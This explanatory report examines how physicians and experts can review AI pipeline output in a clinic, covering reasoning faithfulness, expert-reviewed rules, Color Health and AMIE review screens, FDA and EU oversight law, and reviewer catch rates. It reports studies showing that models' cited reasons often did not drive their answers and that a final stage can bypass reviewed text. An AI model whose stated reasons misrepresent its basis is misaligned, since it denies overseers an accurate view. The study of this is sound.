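The argument from difficulty does little to reassure the clinic, because comparing a kidney result with a limit is easy. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured what models can do without written reasoning. The best model they tested, GPT-5.5, succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. The length of question that the best models can answer at that success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Many decisions supported by a short list of statements probably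 fall within this range already.

A harder task would not solve the problem either, because the model can write the steps it needs after the review. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes an answer that relies strictly on an earlier draft from one that involves further reasoning in the answer stage. If the clinic's last stage reasons afresh from the record, its judgment may depend entirely on text that no physician has seen.

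### Whether readers can pick out the steps that matter

Readers may be bad at recognising the decisive statements, which a reviewer with little time would want to focus on. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people with university degrees to judge which sentence in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. The texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving school mathematics problems. The researchers removed earlier sentences one at a time, had the model regenerate the later sentence, and counted the removed sentence as an influence if the later one's meaning changed.

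Each participant answered 50 questions, each with four options and one right answer. They averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Technical education, experience with AI and extra time made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

One of their examples suggests why the task was so hard. A model working out how far a man runs in a week wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that had influenced this one was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," which few people would choose over a sentence that contains the numbers.

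The experiment also differs substantially from the clinic's problem. Removing the filler changed what the model wrote next, but Levy and colleagues did not test whether it changed the final answer. The participants were not reviewing text in their own field, either. A physician may be much better at seeing that a kidney result should decide a prescription, but she still can't see whether it did.

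A model's account of its reasons doesn't establish what its answer depended on. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the clinical concepts that models cited actually affected their answers. Even anatomical concepts, the category with the highest reported rate, did so only 31.8% of the time. In one case, the model cited a baby's unusual physical features and the mother's substance use, but its answer depended on heart defects and two diagnoses. A reviewer who concentrated on the cited reasons would have checked the wrong facts.

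### What the designer has to show

If code makes the final judgment, the designer must show that it uses only the approved values, which can be done by checking the program and some worked cases. If a language model makes the judgment, the designer needs intervention tests on the complete pipeline, with the same model, instructions and access to records that the clinic will use. Evidence from other settings is a weak substitute. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes faithfulness as the clearest gap in such evaluation, and a small study of multiple-choice questions is the closest thing to a solution it reports.

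The tests should include both real corrections and planted errors. They should cover rules, case facts and missing statements separately, because a model may respond to a new kidney result but not to a new limit. For each edit, an expert should write down the judgment it implies before anyone reruns the pipeline. Some edits, such as changing 52 to 50, should leave the judgment the same, to detect a model that changes its judgment after any edit. The record should sometimes contradict the edit, since bypassing the reviewed text does harm in those cases.

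The number of tests limits what the designer can claim. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. A pipeline that follows all 100 corrections in a test could therefore still ignore about 3% of corrections in general, and the designer would need about 300 successes with no failures to lower that limit to 1%. The designer must test again after changing the model or its instructions. Until the clinic has such results, a physician who changes 52 to 24 should cancel the prescription herself rather than trust the rerun to do it.

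## Reviewing rules that will be reused across cases

General rules take the least work per case to review of any text in a pipeline, because an expert can check a rule once for every later case that uses it. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 patients who ask the clinic for the drug each year have kidney function between 30 and 45. A physician who corrects the limit from 30 to 45 prevents 40 wrong approvals in the first year, provided the last stage applies the rule. If she reviewed only the notes on individual patients, she would have to catch the same wrong limit 40 times.

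If reviewers miss an error in a rule, it recurs whenever the faulty rule is applied. A clinic that reviews its rules only once has one chance to catch the errors in each rule, while a physician who overlooks one patient's miscopied result can still catch a mistake in the next patient's. In network security, overly broad rules cause repeated errors of this kind. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts judged model-written rules for detecting intrusions and complained that many were not specific enough. Such a rule raises a false alarm whenever harmless traffic matches it.

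Reviewing a rule once saves more work the more often the rule is used. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) tracked the rules in Kleene, a system at the Japanese company GA technologies. Kleene turns programmers' past comments on each other's code into rules, and a language model applies them to new code. Over 65 days, 464 rules had at least one opportunity to be useful. The model cited 259 of them, and the 50 most cited accounted for 62.5% of all citations. An expert who had reviewed all 464 would have spent nearly half her effort on rules the model never cited during that time.

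The reviewer could hardly have picked out the useful rules beforehand. Asada and colleagues ranked the rules by features such as their length and whether they contained an example. Keeping the top half would have retained 53.8% of the rules that later produced a comment for a programmer, compared with 49.2% for a random half.

### Nine experts and 61 verdicts

Srinivasan and Menzies ran the most detailed study of expert-reviewed rules. Software such as a database has many settings, and testing one combination can take hours, so they asked whether reviewed rules would help a language model find good settings in at most 24 tests. Their eight tasks had 4 to 23 settings each and included PostgreSQL, a compiler, simulated software projects and one task about life expectancy. They looked up each test result in a table of earlier measurements instead of running the software.

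Nine unpaid specialists, with 2 to 30 years of experience, completed the study. Two of them worked separately on the same simulation. For each task, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote up to ten claims from a description of the settings, without seeing any results. After the expert had judged each claim, the researchers asked one question in each later email. If the model had used the rules to propose a promising configuration that then did badly, they asked the expert why. If the table had no measurement close enough to the proposal, they asked whether the proposal was plausible.

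After 6 to 10 exchanges, the researchers froze the rules and used the same list in 20 trials. Each trial started from four tested configurations. The model received these configurations and the rules, then proposed four more, two predicted to do well and two predicted to do badly. A small statistical program compared the good and bad results and chose the remaining 16 tests.

The experts marked 47 claims valid, 8 in need of modification, 1 invalid and 5 unsure. Since two experts judged the same eight claims, the 61 verdicts appear to cover 53 different claims. The frozen lists held 56 rules, only one more than the 55 that the experts had accepted or modified at the start. The other 72 exchanges therefore barely increased the number of rules, although they may have improved the wording. Experts who start from a model's list seem to stay mostly within it.

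The correspondence with each expert took 5 to 17 days. The longest first reply had 19 lines, and later replies had one to three. Srinivasan and Menzies did not record working time, so the expert time each rule required can't be calculated from their figures.

The expert rejected only one rule, which advised keeping PostgreSQL's full-page writes setting on when *fsync* is off. Full-page writes puts complete copies of data pages into the database's log so that the database can repair a half-written page after a crash. But with *fsync* off, the log itself may not have reached the disk. If the expert had accepted the rule, the model would have read it in all 20 trials as a reason not to turn both settings off together.

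The narrowed version of the rule that divided the two experts on the project simulation has a different weakness. It made the rise in cost and idle time "subject to the scope of the change and existing foundations". This is probably more accurate than the broad version that the second expert approved, but it doesn't specify how small a change must be to qualify, so the model can't determine when the exception applies. An exception for patients who take a certain second drug is much more useful, because the pipeline can check it against the record.

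### Whether the review made the difference

The researchers scaled every objective so that 0 was the best recorded value and 1 the worst, then scored each configuration by its worst objective, so lower scores are better. For example, a database setting at 0.05 for speed and 0.30 for memory scores 0.30. Methods whose results did not differ reliably shared a rank, so several could be best on the same task. The table shows how often each method ranked best.

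| Method | 8 expert tasks | 49 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model with expert-reviewed rules | 7 | not tested |
| Simple optimizer without a language model | 7 | 34 |
| Model without rules | 6 | 36 |
| Model that writes its own rules | 5 | 36 |
| Model that writes rules and checks each proposal against them | 5 | 44 |
| Random choice | 3 | 23 |

By this count, the expert-reviewed rules did no better than an optimizer that needs neither an expert nor a language model and finishes in 0.04 seconds. However, their median score beat both the optimizer and the model without rules on seven tasks and tied on the eighth. The margin was sometimes small. On the task with 23 settings, where the expert had approved only two rules, the median was 0.1138, compared with 0.1231 for the optimizer.

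Even that edge can't be credited to the review, because no method in the comparison used the same claims without review. The experts had passed 47 of the 61 claims unchanged, so the unreviewed lists would have been much like the reviewed ones and might have worked nearly as well. The closest alternative, the model that writes its own rules, wrote a new list in every trial, whereas the reviewed lists were short and fixed, and the researchers had already tried them out on sample proposals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), the plan that Srinivasan and Menzies published before they had results, helps explain why the comparison lacked an unreviewed version. They aimed to compare human and artificial sources of knowledge, not to measure what correction adds.

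Among the automated methods tested on the 49 tasks, the one with model-written rules and the one without rules each had 36 best rankings. The count rose to 44 when the model also checked each proposed configuration against its rules and revised any that broke them. This procedure doesn't test whether the rules are true, so the gain came from following them, and the model would have enforced a false rule just as strictly. The expert-reviewed method had no such enforcement step, and nobody has yet combined expert review with enforcement. But enforcement brought no gain on the eight expert tasks, where a few very bad trials on two tasks worsened the method's average score.

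Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, came closer to isolating the effect of review. At Google, a model drafted a checklist for each of 50 software bugs, stating what a genuine repair must do. One developer corrected the draft, a second confirmed the changes, and a model judge then applied the checklist to proposed repairs. With the drafts, the judge accepted 66% of the repairs that people considered valid, and with the reviewed checklists it accepted 93%. The share of its accepted repairs that people also considered valid rose only from 60% to 65%. The developers had deleted requirements that fitted just one known repair, which may be why the judge stopped rejecting so many valid ones.

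However, the raters who decided which repairs were valid also used the reviewed checklists, so some of the improvement must come from the judge and the raters using the same criteria, whether or not those criteria were better.

The developers changed 44 of the 50 draft checklists (88%), whereas the experts in the configuration study accepted all but 14 of 61 claims (23%) as written. These rates are closer than they look because each checklist contains many statements. If each statement independently had a 23% chance of needing a change, a checklist of eight would have an 88% chance of needing at least one.

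Human selection does not always improve results. *ChainEdit* (2025) presents a method for updating a fact in a model along with its logical consequences. With one model, human-curated rules scored 60.0% and fully automatic rules scored 61.5%. People curated the rules mainly to save computing time, so this is weak evidence about experts who look for falsehoods.

### Useful rule sets with bad rules in them

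A set of rules can raise accuracy even when a reviewer would reject a fair number of them. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, had a model sort items into categories that are easy to confuse, such as "Women's Western Wear" and "Women's Ethnic Wear" in an online shop. They collected its mistakes on labelled examples and had a model write one rule for telling each confused pair apart. This produced 455 rules for the shop's 351 categories, and the system reused them for every product. Adding the rules raised the score on the finest categories, with each category weighted equally, from 74.2 to 76.7.

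The three authors each judged 50 of these rules, chosen at random, and on average accepted 87.3%. If the sample is typical, reviewers would reject about 58 of the 455 rules. The model receives about 28 rules for each product, so usually three or four of them would be rules that a reviewer would reject. The reviewers rejected rules for being incomplete or unhelpful as well as for being wrong, which may be one reason the rejected rules do so little harm overall. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how removing the rejected rules affects accuracy.

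The acceptance rate also does not measure expert review, because the reviewers had invented the method and were not specialists in the shop's catalogue. As an average, it does not show how often they agreed on a rule. They recommend that domain experts approve rules where mistakes have serious consequences. In a clinic, an average gain of 2.5 points would do little to make up for a bad rule about kidney function.

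### Starting from the expert's own decisions

An expert can decide sample cases and let a program work out the rule, instead of correcting a model's rules. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, describe a method in which the model only suggests which factors matter. Their main example is a team deciding whether to apply for a research grant based on seven yes-or-no questions. There are 128 (2^7) possible combinations of answers, which is too many to put to an expert.

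The method relies on *monotonicity*, which here means that improving one factor never changes a decision to apply into a decision not to. If the expert would apply in one situation, she would also apply in any that is at least as good on every factor, and if she would not apply, she would also not apply in any that is no better on any factor. In the worked example, the expert would not apply with a project that is excellent in every respect except its fit with the funder's call. That answer settles all 64 combinations in which the fit is poor, 56 of which earlier answers had not settled. Four answers settle 83 of the 128 combinations.

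This saving increases the usual risk of a reusable rule, because if the expert answers that one question carelessly, the program gets up to 56 combinations wrong. The method also fails when a higher value of a factor is not always better. For example, a patient's blood pressure can be too low or too high for a drug, so a designer would have to replace blood pressure with a factor such as "distance from the safe range".

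Rules built this way can still omit relevant features. In an earlier application that Kovalerchuk and Fegley review, a program derived rules from a radiologist's answers about breast X-rays, using 11 features. The rules matched the same radiologist's diagnoses in only 18 of 30 test cases. The other 12 diagnoses depended on features the radiologist had not been asked about, so the rules would have missed them even if every answer was right.

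### Trying a rule on cases before approving it

Close reading is a poor way to find what a rule leaves out, so several systems show the expert what the rule would do. The system in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) calculates how well each proposed rule fits past records before the expert makes a final selection. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a design from Google Cloud with a working example for invoices, also checks for side effects. Before an expert approves a new rule, a program runs it on existing cases to find any whose outcome it would change unintentionally.

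For the clinic, such a test would list every past patient who was approved but would be refused if the limit rose from 30 to 45. A physician who saw patients on a reduced dose in that list might realise that the rule needs an exception for them. However, matching old records doesn't prove that a rule is right, because if the clinic has used the wrong limit for years, its past decisions will agree with that limit.

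The test should also include cases where the rule should not produce a comment. Asada and colleagues point out that Kleene's automatic checks lack such cases, so they establish only that a rule produces a comment when it should. In an experiment with five pieces of code to which a rule's own exception applied, the model still produced comments requiring a forbidden change in two.

A reviewer should not assume that a rule is sound because it came from a trusted colleague, since a model may have added to what the colleague wrote. Asada and colleagues checked 56 clauses in 12 rules against the programmers' original comments. Only 2 clauses were explicit in the comments, 38 added conditions or steps to something a programmer had written, and 16 matched no passage. The model's additions may have been good, but they needed as much review as any other model text.

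### When qualified experts disagree

The two specialists on the project simulation gave different verdicts on three or four of the eight claims they shared. The first accepted six and modified two, while the second accepted six and was unsure about two. Their lists still led to the same median configuration, with a score of 0.1239. The 16 tests that followed the model's proposals could make up for differences between the rules. No such search follows a decision about a prescription, so the clinic has to deal with the disagreement itself.

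Some disagreements disappear once people write down their criteria. In a preliminary study, Shi and colleagues had three developers judge 52 repairs, each using their own criteria, and agreement was low (a kappa of 0.31). The developers then discussed their differences and wrote shared checklists. Three newcomers who used the checklists reached a kappa of 0.66. When individual developers judged the same repairs by a colleague's criteria, their agreement with their own earlier verdicts was only between 0.35 and 0.49.

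Experts who still disagree may be thinking of different cases. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), which describes a platform for storing practitioners' knowledge, recommends comparing the conditions of two rules before merging them. Suppose one physician sets the kidney limit at 45 and another at 60. If the second is thinking of patients who take another drug, both rules can be kept, each with its condition. If both physicians mean the same patients, the rules conflict, and the platform would record both versions and their shared conditions, and mark the question as unresolved.

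Averaging the two limits to 52.5 would produce a rule that neither physician supports. The clinic can instead use the pipeline where the rules agree, refusing the drug below 45 and allowing it above 60, and have a physician decide the cases in between until her colleagues resolve the disagreement.

A majority vote is quicker, but it discards the minority's reasons. Kovalerchuk and Fegley suggest asking the dissenter to explain, because she may know more about that situation, or the discussion may reveal a missing factor that, once added, brings the experts into agreement. *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts* (2022), a mathematical treatment of the same problem, recommends establishing what the experts agree on, then listing their conflicts, and leaving the resolution for a separate step. Resolving conflicts can be slow. *A Survey on Knowledge Organization Systems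 of Research Fields* (2024) describes four experts who checked the categories in a large medical vocabulary and still had to talk through some disagreements after several rounds of review.

### When an approved rule goes out of date

Explicit rules have long been hard to maintain. According to *RuleChef* (2026), their main problem is the labour of writing and maintaining them rather than their accuracy. A language model now does much of the writing, but a rule that an expert rightly approved can still become false later, even if nobody edits it.

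Medical guidelines give some idea of how fast rules go out of date. According to *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline*, about 20% of recommendations are out of date within three years. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* cites a review of 17 whole guidelines, which estimated that half were outdated after 5.8 years and advised reassessing them every three. Updates have been slower in practice, with *Updated recommendations* finding a median of 7.2 years between versions of nine updated guidelines from NICE, which issues medical guidance in England. If recommendations kept going out of date at the rate of the first three years, about 41% would be outdated after 7.2 years.

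A fixed review date is therefore a backstop at best. For its COVID-19 guidelines, NICE monitored each recommendation continuously and updated it when something triggered a change, as McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*. The clinic could do the same on a small scale, reviewing its limit when the drug's maker issues new advice or when a laboratory changes its formula for estimating kidney function. After a formula change, a result of 45 no longer means quite what it did when the physician approved the limit.

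To act on a trigger, the clinic has to know which rules it affects. Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a system that extracts rules from companies' guideline documents and stores each with a permanent identifier and a link to its source. When a company revises a document, the system reconciles the new rules with the stored ones instead of starting again. Omran and colleagues also record who approved a rule, when, and for which cases. With records like these, a physician can reread only the few rules that a new guideline affects.

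Teams seldom remove rules without such a prompt. GA technologies had deleted only 37 of the 544 rules it ever deployed. Asada and colleagues found that usage is a poor guide to a rule's value, which makes it a poor basis for choosing which rules to delete. Of 79 comments that cited a rule, 45 contained no request to change the code, so a frequently cited rule may accomplish little. A rule about a rare and dangerous drug combination might apply to only one patient a year, and a clinic that deleted its least-used rules first would lose it.

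## Reviewing the facts and drafts of a single case

Once the clinic's physicians have set the kidney limit at 45, they can leave it alone until the evidence changes, but somebody has to check each patient's new kidney result. Color Health and Google have both built systems for this kind of review. Color Health's system shows the physician short answers with their sources, while Google's shows a finished draft.

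### Answers that a physician can correct one by one

Color Health's oncology system has the clinician review each patient in two rounds. In the first, she sees the model's answers to the guideline's questions, or *decision factors*, such as whether a scan showed anything suspicious but inconclusive. She can open the explanation and quotations behind each answer, and she changes any answer she thinks is wrong before code applies the rules. In the second round, she sees the recommended tests, each marked as done or missing, and can edit, add, move or remove them.

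Al-Dajani and colleagues tried the system on the records of 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer from the University of California, San Francisco. They ran each case twice, once with the records up to diagnosis and once with everything up to the start of treatment. A primary care physician who worked for Color and did not know the patients reviewed the output.

Across the 200 runs, the system answered 12,532 questions, and the physician changed 260 of the answers (2.1%). When the researchers later classified these changes, they found that 1.3% of all answers had been real system errors, 0.7% had been changed because of quirks in the study data, such as placeholders left by anonymisation, and 0.1% had been changed wrongly by the physician. The physician also changed 135 of 2,971 recommended tests (4.5%), and a few of those changes (0.3% of all tests) were mistakes. In both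 rounds, the physician made very roughly one wrong change for every 13 or 14 right ones.

Al-Dajani and colleagues describe the system as more than 95% accurate, but their figures measure only how often one physician left its output unchanged. Nobody compared the output with an independent set of correct answers, so any error the physician missed counted as a success.

The timings suggest that the physician could have missed some. The median time for approving the factors was 5.2 minutes for breast cancer and 2.3 minutes for colon cancer, and the recommendations took another 2.1 minutes in each. A breast cancer case had about 89 factors and a colon cancer case had 36, which leaves less than four seconds per factor. That is too little time to read an explanation and check the cited sentences, so the physician must have approved most answers at a glance. Al-Dajani and colleagues call the times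 a rough indication and contrast them with the hours that physicians say they spend on a new case, which they did not measure.

A low error rate per answer also adds up over a long list. The physician found about 160 real errors in 200 runs, or four for every five times the system processed a patient's records. They fell into three groups:

- **Wrong inferences (40.4%).** The model answered that a patient was past menopause because she was over 50. The physician changed the answer to unknown because the record did not settle it.
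- **Date errors (36.6%).** The model calculated that a patient was over 65 at diagnosis, when she was 56.
- **Ambiguous questions (23.0%).** One question asked whether a breast cancer was "advanced disease (stage III)", which left it unclear whether stage IV counted.

The ambiguous questions are faults in reusable text, so the physician needs a way to report them to whoever maintains the rules, as well as a way to correct the answer for one patient.

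The second round exposed problems that were hard to see in the list of answers. The system recommended a PET-CT scan for one patient because it treated her kidney failure and enlarged heart as signs that the cancer had affected her organs. The physician removed the recommendation because neither condition came from the cancer. Such clinical judgments accounted for 39.2% of the valid corrections to the recommendations.

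Another 47.2% were date errors, some of which did not affect the system's recommendation. For example, it advised genetic testing for a patient because she was under 65, but gave her age as 62 instead of 55. The recommendation was still correct, as was the system's "yes" to whether she was under 65. A physician who checks only that answer will not notice the wrong age in the explanation, and the error might affect the result of another rule.

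### A draft that already contains a diagnosis

AMIE, a research system from Google, interviews patients by text chat and works out what may be wrong with them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a "guardrailed" version that may not give patients any advice about their own diagnosis or treatment. A physician has to authorise that advice afterwards.

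The system works in stages, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model:

1. One component takes the patient's history and asks further questions to separate the likely diagnoses. It then summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it.
2. A second component checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual advice.
3. A third component writes a *SOAP note*, a standard medical format with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and examination findings (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and the plan.

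The patient therefore checks the facts before the physician does, which is useful because the patient may be the only one who knows a symptom is missing.

The physician works on a screen with the conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. She can edit every part of the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Google's researchers designed the screen after interviewing ten outpatient physicians, some of whom asked to see the original conversation and to edit the sections.

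In a test of the system, actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. They went through each scenario once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had produced them, and a separate panel of physicians judged the results.

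| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Panel rated the combined result favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

AMIE's drafts led to the best results, but the reviewers' edits did not reliably improve them. The edits made AMIE's list of diagnoses better in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. They also tended to make its choice of investigations worse and its follow-up advice better. The panel judged that the reviewers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios.

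Part of the explanation may be that AMIE's diagnoses were usually right to begin with, so edits had more chances to spoil a correct diagnosis than to fix a wrong one. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that the reviewers had no training in the task and could not question the patient directly. Some reviewers edited for the patient and others for the next physician or for billing, and the panel may have had a different reader in mind. Doctors often disagree about what makes a good note, so some edits the panel marked down may have been reasonable.

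Many edits simply shortened AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnoses. A shorter note is quicker to read, but it gives the next physician less information if she doubts the diagnosis.

Vedadi and colleagues found invented or misremembered details at a rate of 12.5% for AMIE, compared with 21% for the early-career physicians and 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In one case, AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely, all before a physician saw the draft. The researchers report that reviewers consistently corrected such errors, but they base this on reading the edits and do not say what share of the errors was corrected.

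Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but this comparison is weaker than the others because it spans two studies. The reviewers also needed slightly longer for AMIE's drafts than for the human ones, and described the reading and editing as hard work. The comparison with human clinicians also calls for caution, because the clinicians had never worked under these rules and it is unusual for a physician to practise by text chat without giving advice.

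### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AMIE with 100 real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE told the patients about possible diagnoses itself, while a physician watched the conversation live and could interrupt, so the study did not test the edit-and-authorise design. The clinician who later saw the patient received the conversation and a summary.

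The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. They made remarks to patients three times, once to correct AMIE after it placed a past operation in the future. Dates also caused many of the errors in Color Health's system, so a physician with little time has good reason to check the dates.

In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, treating clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read the conversation or the summary before the appointment. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to email the documents. Some clinicians complained that the documents arrived outside their usual preparation time, which made them go over the same patient more than once. Clinicians returned surveys for only about 61% of the patients, so the true share of unread documents could be higher or lower.

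Clinicians who had read the material found it helpful in 75% of cases. In interviews, they described a shift from "data gathering to data verification" during the visit. They could resolve a doubtful statement by asking the patient about it, which the reviewers in the simulation could not do.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of 98 patients, but it was at the top of the list for only 55. A clinician who always accepted the first suggestion would have been wrong about 43 patients.

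### What to put on the review screen

Suppose the clinic's model has again copied last year's kidney result of 52 and not used last week's 24. On a screen like Color Health's, the physician sees the question "Is kidney function at least 45?", the answer "yes", and a quotation from last year's lab report. If she notices the date, she changes the answer to "no", and code withdraws the approval.

On a screen like AMIE's, she reads that the patient's kidneys are healthy enough for the drug and that he should start it. To find the error, she has to work back from a conclusion that already sounds reasonable. If she finds it, she has to correct the assessment, the plan and the message as well as the number. If she overlooks the message, the patient will still read that he may start the drug.

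A full draft does have the advantage of showing how the facts fit together. The physician in Color Health's study objected to the PET-CT scan after seeing it recommended because of kidney failure and an enlarged heart. A list of separate answers could also hide the fact that a patient's kidney function is 47 and falling. Showing the facts before the conclusion, as Color Health does, gives the physician a chance to catch both kinds of problem.

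She could also form her own view before seeing the model's output. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists diagnosed difficult cases alone and then looked at an AI system's suggestions. Each corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing a suggestion that differed from their own, though they sometimes adopted a wrong one. But forming an independent view takes time, and a physician with 89 factors to approve is unlikely to do it for each one.

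Source citations help most when the model has invented something, because there is no sentence to quote, but they help less when the model has chosen the wrong source. If the model takes the number 52 from last year's laboratory report instead of a more recent one, a physician who only checks that the quotation matches the answer will approve it. The screen should therefore show the date of each result and any later results of the same test.

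Missing information is harder to cite. If the model writes that the patient has never reacted badly to the drug, it may have no sentence to quote, so the physician needs to know which documents it searched. Color Health's "unknown" helps distinguish a record that rules something out from one that doesn't mention it. AMIE provides the full conversation, but the physician has to read all of it to check whether the note omits a symptom.

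Adding more text is not an easy solution. Brodeur and colleagues withheld AMIE's written reasoning from the clinicians, mainly because it was too long to read before a visit. They also found that AMIE grew more confident during its conversations, but that its confidence had no clear relation to whether its diagnoses were right.

Al-Dajani and colleagues propose that later versions of their system show a confidence score next to each answer, so that clinicians can look harder at the doubtful ones. The system might also ask for a second review when a clinician overrules a confident answer. If the scores are as uninformative as AMIE's were, they would direct clinicians' attention to the wrong places. A score may work better for a simple fact than for a diagnosis, but developers would have to test it before showing it to clinicians.

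### The American test: can the professional review the basis?

In the United States, the design of the review screen can affect whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices, interprets them:

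1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results in a record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

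Software that fails a condition can still reach the market, but the FDA may regulate it as a device. The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on that month's revision, notes that the guidance relies on the same statutory test as before.

The fourth condition is the closest American law comes to a rule on reviewing intermediate statements. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by identifying the information the software uses and explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values, and put the information that matters most to the decision first without overloading the reader. Showing both kidney results with their dates fits this advice well, but showing only "may start" does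 not.

The third condition is a separate problem for the clinic because its pipeline gives one answer instead of a list of options, and the FDA normally treats a single specific output as failing that condition. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that gives recommendations to patients counts as a device, so the exemption would probably not cover AMIE as the Boston patients used it. The guardrailed version comes closer to qualifying because a physician receives its recommendations first.

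When a language model writes both a diagnosis and the reasons for it, the reasons may not be what produced the diagnosis, as the experiments on edited reasoning showed. This makes it less clear what a physician is reviewing. She can still check whether the conversation and the guidelines support the diagnosis, and the FDA's advice focuses on that kind of evidence.

The FDA's test also concerns what the software lets physicians do, so a developer does not have to show that physicians catch errors. The guidance is not binding, and it mentions only that some developers may need usability testing. The FDA excludes urgent decisions from the exemption because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. But a decision that isn't urgent may still get very little attention. The physician in Color Health's study spent under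 four seconds on each factor, even though there was no emergency.

### The European duty: can somebody overrule the system?

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach and makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

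- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system.

The measures depend on the risk, and the company that makes the system can either build them in or specify them for the organisation that uses it. Article 14 does not expressly require the system to show the facts behind its output. A physician could have every power the article lists and still approve the drug for the patient with a kidney function of 24, because nothing on her screen shows that the value of 52 is out of date.

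The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, the article requires only that somebody be able to intervene.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI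 in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review notes that the second group includes medical devices.

The clinic's pipeline would probably have to comply from August 2028 if European law treats it as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that only a narrow group of devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, might escape the high-risk category. The final amendment did not adopt the European Parliament's proposal to handle medical AI through medical device law. However, the European Commission separately proposed revising medical device law in December 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* notes that this revision could still make device law the main set of rules for medical AI.

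## How often reviewers notice a false statement

The American and European rules concern whether a physician *can* check a system's output, not whether she finds the errors. Researchers can measure how many she finds only if they know which statements are false, and nobody knew that in Color Health's trial.

Suppose the clinic's pipeline writes 1,000 statements and 30 of them are false. A physician marks 25 statements as defective, of which 15 are false and 10 are sound. Her catch rate is 15 out of 30, or 50%. Her false alarm rate, the share of sound statements she wrongly marks, is 10 out of 970, or about 1%.

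The reviewer classified 975 of the 1,000 statements correctly, for an overall accuracy of 97.5%. A colleague who approves everything unread scores 97%. Overall accuracy barely distinguishes the two because only 30 of the statements are false. The catch rate, the share of false statements a reviewer rejects, does distinguish them. It is not enough on its own, though, because a reviewer who rejects every statement catches all 30 errors.

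### A loss that the average conceals

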